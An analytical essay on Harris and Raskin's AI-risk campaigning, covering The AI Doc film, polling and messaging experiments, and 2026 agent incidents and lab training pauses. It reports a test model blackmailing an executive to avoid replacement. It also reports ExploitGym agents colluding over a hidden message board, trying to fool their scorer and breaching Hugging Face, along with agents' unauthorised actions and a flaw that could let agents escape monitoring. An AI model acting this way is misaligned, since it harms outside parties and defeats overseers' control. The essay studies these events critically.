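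Harris is one of more than 40 people interviewed on camera, but he has a larger role than most. The film ends with his call to action and a code viewers can scan to reach a campaign website. Harris has no financial stake in the film, though the Center could gain supporters from it.

### Cinemas and critics

The film opened in 786 cinemas and took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 in two weeks, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). At $12 a ticket, about 106,000 people saw it in those two weeks, and the opening weekend drew fewer than 70 people per cinema. *An Inconvenient Truth* took about $24 million in American cinemas in 2006. More people will have seen *The AI Doc* since its home release on 14 April, but it would need a very large home audience to approach the 38 million households Netflix counted for *The Social Dilemma*.

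Critics mostly liked *The AI Doc* (2026), with 49 favourable reviews out of 57 listed on Apple TV. The most common complaint was that Roher rarely challenged the people he interviewed. After a screening on 28 May, a panel of Dartmouth College professors agreed that the film amplified hype and anxiety that help AI companies win investment and customers, according to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices*. Harris wants fear of AI to slow the companies down, whereas the panel thought that fear could make their products look more powerful and so more valuable.

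### The charge of false balance

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had criticised the 2023 talk, reviewed the film for Techdirt in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. She objected that it puts Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who expects AI to kill everyone, as if their views deserved equal weight. The pairing is a weak example of false balance, because the typical researcher in AI Impacts' surveys put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 5 or 10 per cent. Many researchers therefore share Yudkowsky's worry, even though his certainty is unusual.

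Weiss-Blatt has a better case when she complains about what the film leaves out. Roher doesn't mention that Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, or that Connor Leahy, another interviewee, has proposed a 20-year pause in AI development. She also points out that Harris appears to stand between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, although the Future of Life Institute had given his Center $500,000 for policy work and for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about extinction, a grant viewers should have known about.

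She also disputes three factual claims. The first concerns a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace Claude and was having an affair, and Claude threatened to expose the affair. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher, tells Roher that it "learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers tried hundreds of prompts before they got this result. Nobody told Claude to blackmail anyone, but the researchers had arranged the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way to avoid being replaced, and Ladish should have said so.

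Harris exaggerated the results of the same test in April, when he told the podcaster Sam Harris that other companies' models "all" resorted to blackmail between 79 and 96 per cent of the time, according to The Singju Post's transcript. Those were among the highest rates for the 16 models Anthropic tested, and some of the others rarely resorted to blackmail. He did add that Anthropic had since trained a newer model to do so much less often.

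Leahy's claim that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI is partly right. A sandwich shop needs a permit and can expect health inspections, while no American agency has to approve an AI model before its release. Weiss-Blatt points out that consumer, employment and privacy laws already apply to AI, but they apply to sandwich shops too.

She criticises the journalist Karen Hao's statement that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Hao had to correct a figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. Data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons of water in a year, while golf courses there used 29 billion. These county totals don't rule out a shortage in a particular town, but they make the general warning look exaggerated.

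### The Day After

*The Day After* follows people in and around Kansas City before and after a Soviet missile attack. Harris and Raskin say more than 100 million people watched it, making it the most watched television event in history. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million Americans. Even 100 million would be fewer than the roughly 106 million who had watched the last episode of the comedy MASH nine months earlier.

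The founders' main evidence is the film's effect on Ronald Reagan. After watching a tape of it in October 1983, Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed" and that America must do all it could to prevent a nuclear war. Raskin quotes this passage but leaves out that Reagan, in the same sentence, also wrote that America must do all it can "to have a deterrent", which meant keeping its nuclear weapons.

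Raskin also says the film taught Reagan that nobody could win a nuclear war. But Reagan had said in a radio address in April 1982, a year and a half before he saw it, that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Harris adds that the White House sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a note crediting him with a part in the later talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. Meyer said in 2010 that this story was a myth. The film may still have strengthened Reagan's convictions, but the treaty also needed Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

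On the evening of the film's broadcast, Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans before and after it aired. Opinion on nuclear policy hardly moved, though many people had expected a big shift. For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They thought the polls were misleading, because a film can change how much people think about nuclear war, or whether they believe they can help prevent it, without changing their views on nuclear policy.

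That is a more modest effect than Harris and Raskin claim, but it could still matter, since politicians respond to voters' priorities as well as their beliefs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1989 study as evidence that a film can make an issue more prominent. It also explains why AI may be harder to film. Viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Nobody has a comparable memory of losing control of a machine. Kwan made a similar point when he told Harris and Raskin that nuclear war has one obvious worst case, whereas you could make "a million movies" about AI.

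Harris also argues that a film can create common knowledge, meaning that people know something and know that everyone else knows it. This is a good reason to want a mass audience, because someone who fears AI but thinks nobody else does is unlikely to act. A single broadcast on one of three big networks could create common knowledge in 1983, but a film that sold perhaps 100,000 cinema tickets over two weeks could not.

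### What the founders warn about now

Harris and Raskin no longer set aside the danger they put to one side in 2023, and two others have also moved up.

| | Talk of March 2023 | Interviews of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "Not what we're here to talk about", though the speakers kept returning to it | The leading danger, with examples from tests and training runs |
| Jobs | One of the usual complaints about AI | A threat to people's political power as well as their wages |
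| Concentrated power | Mainly a risk to elections | A risk that a few companies or governments will dominate everyone else |
| Social media | Half the structure of the talk, as "first contact" | A short example of how incentives predict outcomes |

Harris now says that in a race between the United States and China, "AI will win". One of his examples is a model at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during its training, a problem that slower public release would not have prevented.

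Harris's argument about jobs and power comes from an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine on the "intelligence curse". A government that earns most of its money from oil has less need of its people's work and taxes, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Harris argues that a government would treat people the same way if AI produced most of the country's income. The comparison has exceptions, such as Norway, which had a strong democracy before it found oil and kept it afterward. But it explains why people who lose their jobs could also lose political influence, which arguments about the newsfeed and the race for attention could not explain.

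Raskin describes the problem as a choice between two bad outcomes. If everyone can use the most capable AI, some people will use it to attack hospitals or design diseases. If only a few companies or governments can, they will gain power that nobody can check. He said in the Masters of Scale podcast episode *The race no one can win* that the world needs a path between them, which is much harder to describe than a slower product launch.

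Social media is now a smaller part of the argument. Harris calls it a "baby AI" that only chose posts, and says that "literally everything" he and his colleagues predicted about it came true. That claim is too strong, given the mixed evidence on polarisation and teenage mental health. He still uses social media in his answer to the claim that America must beat China.

The founders have also admitted that they once dismissed loss of control, the danger they now put first in their warnings. In about 2015, Harris attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do good by careful calculation. He recalled being frustrated that they worried about future AI when, in his view, social media was already a runaway AI. He told Sam Harris that he "was really wrong later", when AI improved so much. By his own account, his concern with social media was part of the reason he overlooked loss of control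 for years. Raskin said he used to roll his eyes at researchers who talked about AI systems colluding against people.

He still blames the race for nearly every harm. In the same interview he attributed copyright theft, teenage suicides, lost jobs and military rivalry to "the arms race dynamic". The race probably contributes to each of them, but blaming it for all of them gives little help in deciding which rule to write first.

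### The Center's account of its influence

The Center for Humane Technology says on its page about *The AI Dilemma* that the talk reached 3.6 million views, informed briefings to governors, encouraged safety teams inside companies and introduced ideas such as "the AI race" into mainstream conversation. These claims appear next to a request for donations.

The view count is plausible. The talk had passed 1.6 million views by May 2023, so almost half of the total came in its first two months. But one person can account for several views, and a view doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The claim about the AI race is weaker, because researchers had written about such races for years. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of one, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013. The Center may well have briefed governors and encouraged safety teams, but it names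 none of them. The influence that others confirm is on a few film-makers, who say the talk led them to make *The AI Doc*.

The audience claimed for *The Social Dilemma* has also grown. Harris's speaker biography for the Milken Institute puts it at more than 150 million viewers, 50% higher than the Center's figure.

### What the public already thinks

Harris told the Associated Press that if 99 per cent of people understood the basics of AI, they would say it "doesn't sound good". Polls suggest that most Americans didn't need persuading. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and 9 per cent preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and was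 still about 50 per cent in 2025. The rise came in the months when ChatGPT spread and Harris and Raskin were giving their talk, so nobody can say how much of it the talk caused.

Raskin often makes the same point with a poll. He said this year that only 5 per cent of Americans want unregulated AI to go as fast as possible. He did not name his source, but the figure matches a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Because the institute campaigns for limits on AI and has funded the Center, the Gallup figure is safer to use, and it supports nearly the same conclusion.

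People who worry about AI do not necessarily think about it much. Trippenbach and colleagues, who mostly work for groups that want stronger AI policy, report a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Around 60 per cent worried about losing control of it, and a similar share worried about its effect on relationships. Yet people put AI well below war, climate change and unemployment when they listed important problems. Harris's talk of "clarity" would suit a public unaware of the danger better than the people in this survey, who already worry about AI but have other priorities.

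The same survey contains some support for the social-media precedent. Forty-two per cent of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33 per cent who thought they did, and many named social-media companies and their leaders as part of the problem, so distrust might carry over from one industry to the other. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of opinion in seven countries, found no significant link between people's trust in technology firms and their support for regulating AI. Support rose with how risky people thought AI was. If the memory of Facebook makes people want AI laws, it probably does so by making AI seem dangerous, not just by making companies seem dishonest.

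### What the experiments found

Opinion polls can't show how a warning affects people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

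The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce the drop. Participants in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

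This is good evidence against Weiss-Blatt's complaint that the 2023 talk distracted people from real problems, at least for individual readers. It doesn't settle how warnings affect institutions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that warnings could still affect which problems governments and funders choose to work on. Hoes and Gilardi also tested headlines that people read once, and listening to Harris for an hour might have a larger effect or annoy people more.

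Trippenbach and colleagues asked instead what would make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked which was most and which was least likely to get them to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers that relate to their own lives. Searches for "AI regulation" rose when newspapers reported Adam Raine's suicide, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout.

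The test is limited because it asked people to choose between messages, not to sign anything, and because it had only three messages per theme, so one badly written message could lower a whole theme's score, as happened with mental health. The ranking is still awkward for Harris, because the danger he now leads with did worst and children, the theme closest to his old campaign against social media, did nearly best. Hoes and Gilardi's result is compatible with this, since people can come to think that AI might end the world without writing to their senator about it.

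A 2026 experiment with parents comes closest to testing the race argument. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, researchers told some of 993 parents that unrestricted AI tools weaken children's skill with numbers. Those parents' beliefs about the tools became more negative by 0.43 standard deviations, a large change for a short message. Yet they wanted the tools for their own children as much as before, and became more willing to support restrictions on everyone. Harris would expect this, because a parent who fears that other children will get ahead may be unwilling to hold back alone but may welcome a rule that applies to everyone. The result also suggests that a successful warning about AI would increase support for laws before it changed what people buy.

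Harris warns about the race with China as a reason to slow down, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American officials and companies use it to argue against regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to win is "to outrace them in innovation". People who hear only that there is a race could draw either lesson, though the article is a legal argument and does not test how audiences respond.

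There is less evidence on analogies. *From tools to thieves*, a 2025 study of the metaphors people use for AI, collected more than 12,000 responses from Americans over a year. The metaphors people chose predicted how much they trusted AI, but people who already trust it may choose friendlier ones. Outside AI, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported in 2011 that readers who saw crime described as a beast wanted more policing than those who saw it described as a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with an added no-metaphor version and did not find the effect. Experts also disagree about whether analogies fit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy.

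No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of comparing AI with social media, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could write four versions of a three-minute warning about AI companies racing each other. One would contain only the warning, another would add the comparison with social media, a third would introduce the speaker as someone who had warned about social media in *The Social Dilemma*, and the last would do both. Harris combines the precedent with his own reputation, which his NBC interview relied mostly on, and this design would separate their effects.

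To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two versions, the researchers would need about 1,570 people for each, or roughly 6,300 in all, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Participants would say how worried they are, then choose between slowing public releases and regulating what companies do before release. If the comparison raised worry but pushed people towards slowing public releases, it would persuade them while steering them to the wrong remedy. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether either effect lasted.

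## The agent incidents and pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 tested, though not by experiment, two claims that Harris and Raskin made in 2023. They had said that the danger came mainly from releasing AI to the public, so companies needed only to slow deployment, and that no company could stop alone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent, a model that can act on computers as well as write, had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.

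In August OpenAI published a technical report on what had happened. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and use security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and had to exploit one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using its models for hacking, so that it could measure the models' full ability. Roughly a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a timeline by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

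Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. They all fetched software from the same internal store, and on 8 July some began leaving each other messages in its folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Two of the three work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it.

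Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained it, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 of them turned to Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

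OpenAI had several chances to prevent this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted. In late May a team inside the company saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the software store. Staff took the store offline and blocked the known flaws, and the company resumed its hacking tests two days later. It did not notice suspicious activity again until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

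Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, called the decision to continue testing "reckless". But nobody has published evidence that OpenAI continued the tests because it feared a rival. The company says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and a company with no competitors could make the same mistake.

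### Harm before release

The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that slowed public releases would not have affected it. Harris had told his audience in 2023 that research could continue at full speed, but the attack came out of research. OpenAI also says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, its public products had better safeguards than its internal models.

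Slower release could even lead to more incidents of this kind. Harris wanted companies to show that a system was safe before selling it, and they can do that only by testing it, sometimes with the safeguards off, as in ExploitGym. A rule that requires more testing before release needs to cover how companies contain the models they are testing, and the 2023 proposal did not address containment.

Other incidents followed the same pattern. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that an outside evaluator had set up wrongly. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that agents in its tests had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 runs. Independent researchers then found that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming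 wiki in May and June, turning it into another message board. Many of these cases came to light because people had started looking, so they do not show that such behaviour suddenly became more common.

Released products remained a danger. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths concern chatbots that anyone could use, and The Indian Express (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that, while trying to get its user into a full gym class, found a flaw in the booking system and removed another customer from the waiting list. Slower deployment would reduce harms like these. It might also help the United States stay ahead of China, as Harris argued in 2023. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 behind if it could not follow American work. But according to the same article, holding models back "doesn't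 slow how fast capabilities grow", and the trouble in July came from a model's capabilities, not its availability.

### How Harris read the event

In September Harris told NBC that evidence of AI systems acting on their own deserved the same attention as intelligence warnings before the 11 September 2001 attacks, The Indian Express reported. He said that one of the investigators had described the incident as roughly halfway to a full AI takeover. That was Ajeya Cotra's personal opinion, based on comparing the attack with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier, and the three investigators did not list it among their findings. The attack did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers.

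He now distinguished between "tool" AI, which people control, and autonomous systems that nobody can control, whichever country builds them. In 2023 he had mostly asked whether the public could use a system. In an interview recorded in October he asked for a "red line" before AI automates its own development in a closed loop, which would happen entirely inside a company, according to Freedom Bunker's *We're At The 'Uncontrollability Point'* (2026). He said people at the labs, whom he did not name, expected this within three to 12 months. He still wanted to restrict the release of one class of system, saying it should be illegal to publish open models with dangerous biological abilities.

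He overstated some of his evidence again. ChinaTechNews' *Former Google employee & nonprofit co-founder adds to growing calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that 1,300 employees of the top AI labs had signed a letter "saying we need to slow down frontier development", but what they had asked for was more cautious than that.

### Can one company stop?

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The early version had 1,171 signatories, and a later count put the number at 1,386. They wanted the option of slowing down later. Like Raskin, they argued that they needed help because each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Dario Amodei, who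 runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so even people with the authority to order a slowdown were saying that it would be difficult to do alone.

Anthropic had already acted on that reasoning. Its safety policy had committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that commitment, and under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor and Transformer reported. This is probably the clearest evidence for Harris and Raskin's claim, since Anthropic had emphasized safety more than any of its rivals and still concluded that stopping alone was a mistake.

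When asked in Washington in late July whether he would discuss deceleration with the White House, Sam Altman replied, "I wouldn't use the word deceleration", according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*. Within weeks OpenAI was holding back some of its training, and by the end of November OpenAI and Anthropic had separately slowed down five times.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason given or reported |
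|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; the large run restarted on 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training and outside hacking tests | Several weeks for the training | Its models' unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
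| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; Astra 6.2 came out by late November | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| Anthropic, November | The main training run for its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Stronger safeguards; no incident |

Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had moved resources into safety during the August pause. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security targets before returning to its old job. Axios also noted that neither company "is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions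 to slow down".

For a day in September, a joint slowdown looked possible. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating between countries. Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised to do the same. But evaluators do little to slow a company down, and Anthropic still wanted others to join it in the steps that would.

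On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he also said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and FOX News Radio reported that he and members of his administration had questioned why the warnings came so soon before the midterm elections. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which no court can enforce. Auditors may well catch another incident like July's, but none of the three commitments limits how fast a company trains its next model.

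OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had set teams of agents to break out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI saying it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

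Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain by the need to clean up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a large model, from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He said no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress on security disappointed him. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will lose less than six weeks of progress. It could also afford to wait because it had raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing 11 days earlier, and a new public company may gain from looking careful.

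OpenAI replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it did not announce a matching delay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei wants in federal law, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei argued that voluntary steps would never get every company to take part.

Harris had told Lester Holt in 2023 that no single company could realistically pause. Taken literally, that was wrong, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused. Raskin's version, that no single player can stop the race, has held up so far, because neither company's pause made a rival stop. All the pauses were short, and four of the five followed misbehaviour by the companies' own models, when they had more to lose by carrying on as normal. Nobody knows yet whether Anthropic will lose customers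 or researchers by waiting until January, which would be a better test of what a company loses by pausing alone.

### The race to the precipice

Ten years before Harris and Raskin's talk, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out when such a race becomes dangerous. In their 2013 model, *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

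The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Enmity is 0.5, so each team values a rival's safe success at half its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the trailing team can accept defeat, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. It could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but winning would then also be worth about 0.2, so it would gain nothing. If the leader were any more careful, the trailing team would overtake. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

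The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead doubles to 0.4, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. Halving the enmity instead has the same effect. Two equally capable teams with any enmity would take no precautions, because each could win by being slightly less careful than the other.

This makes Anthropic's February policy look less like a betrayal and more like what the model predicts, where a company can be only as careful as its lead allows. It also gives some support to Harris's remark to TMZ that the race involves powerful men who hate losing to each other, and that public pressure might bring them together. Personal rivalry is a poor explanation for most of what companies do, but in this model it makes a close race more dangerous.

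Armstrong and colleagues also found that danger tends to rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team that cannot tell how close its rival is has less reason to give up its last precautions. This finding raises a problem for a proposal made this autumn. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published a measure of how its pretraining has improved and called on other companies to do the same, as a way to pace progress. Companies need such figures to check on each other once they have agreed on a limit, but without an agreement they would mainly use them to judge how fast they have to go.

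The model simplifies a lot by assuming that teams choose once, that the first AI settles everything, and that no government or customer punishes a careless team. It is useful for showing which way the risk moves when the lead or the enmity changes, but its percentages depend on invented scales.

### What a shared disaster does to the race

The earlier two-platform example of the attention economy can also show what changes when the companies themselves could suffer a disaster. The invented earnings stay the same, but "exploiting" now means racing ahead on AI. Each company earns 10 if both slow down and 7 if both race. If only one races, it earns 14 and the other earns 5. In this version, a disaster would also cost each company 100, whichever of them caused it. The chance of a disaster is zero if both slow down, 5 per cent if one races and 6 per cent if both do.

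A company that races alone now expects 9 (14 minus 5), and its slower rival expects 0 (5 minus 5). If both race, each expects 1 (7 minus 6).

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | A expects 10, B expects 10 | A expects 0, B expects 9 |
| Company A races | A expects 9, B expects 0 | A expects 1, B expects 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 10 by slowing down too and 9 by racing. Neither company then gains by breaking away, so mutual restraint is stable, unlike in the original example. But if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down, so mutual racing is also stable. Each company will therefore choose based on what it expects its rival to do. With these figures, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

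That explains why so many people in the industry ask for proof. In June Anthropic said that a pause would require the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A promise matters a great deal in this game if the other side believes it, whereas in the attention race, a company that trusted its rival to hold back would have had even more reason not to hold back itself.

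If the disaster were ten times less likely, its chance would be 0.5 per cent if one company races and 0.6 per cent if both do. Racing alone would then bring 13.5, against 10 for joint restraint. If the other company is racing, keeping up would bring 6.4 and holding back 4.5. A company would therefore do better by racing whatever its rival does, as in the attention economy. Racing alone stops being better than joint restraint when its chance of disaster reaches 4 per cent, because the expected loss then equals the extra 4 in earnings.

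Both companies can end up racing even if only one thinks the danger is small. Suppose A believes the 5 per cent estimate and B the 0.5 per cent one. B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, does better by racing too. A government could change this by fining whoever races, as in the earlier example. Fear of disaster deters racing less than a fine does, because a disaster also hits the company that held back, while a fine falls only on the one that raced.

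This differs from the race for attention, in which the harm fell on users and left the companies' earnings untouched. A company that expects to lose everything in an AI disaster has a selfish reason to want restraint, so the chief executives' September statements make some sense. That reason is still too weak from the public's point of view, because the 100 is only what each company would lose. Many harms from AI also fall on others, as those of social media did. Hugging Face bore some of the harm from OpenAI's July mistake, and when a child who uses a chatbot dies, the family suffers the loss.

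The result also depends on the second racer adding only one percentage point of risk. If the chance of disaster with both racing were above 7 per cent, slowing down would be the better choice even against a rival that raced. Nobody can measure these chances, which is the main reason to treat the example as a way of thinking about the race and not as a forecast.

### The sceptics

Some people would put the chance of disaster far below the turning point. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and has founded several technology companies, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that extinction by AI was "a made-up risk" that people had learned from films. He compared its likelihood to that of aliens landing tomorrow. Films may explain why the idea is familiar, but that doesn't show how likely it is. His argument is stronger if he means that the July attack was evidence of cheating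 and not of any plan to harm people.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, made a similar point to Fortune (2026). He said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously while it worked out what it could do. His view carries some weight because the company's engineers had more reason than most to be angry. But Harris's argument doesn't depend on the agents being malicious. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside the rules and joined it anyway, to help other agents cheat a test.

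Others doubt the companies' motives. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, critics quickly accused the employees who signed the July letter of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, and pointed out that they could stop the work on their own. The race model offers a partial reply, since a company that stops alone may gain nothing and lose its influence. But rules written with the help of the largest labs could still keep smaller ones out. Noah Giansiracusa, the mathematician who had criticised the plane comparison, told Scientific American that Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown was not genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Five months later Amodei delayed a training run by six weeks, which does not settle whether he was sincere.

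Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who counted the election deepfakes, gave the most developed alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly and keep people in charge where mistakes would be serious. They argue that a badly controlled system would make too many errors to be worth using. They see races that sacrifice safety as a problem in particular industries, which regulators can deal with one at a time.

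Self-driving cars fit their argument. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of the taxi company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on the service. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding. In the terms of the table above, carelessness hurt only the company responsible, so restraint was the better choice. The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", an odd insult given the DMV's role in the Cruise case. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

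The July attack partly supports and partly weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They recommend ordinary engineering precautions, such as giving a system no more access than it needs, and OpenAI had given many of its agents the same password to a shared software store. Such precautions might have prevented everything that followed. But their argument also relies on slow adoption, and these agents did their damage before anyone had adopted the model behind them, so no customer could have rejected it for making errors.

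Ordinary precautions also have to keep working as models improve. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.
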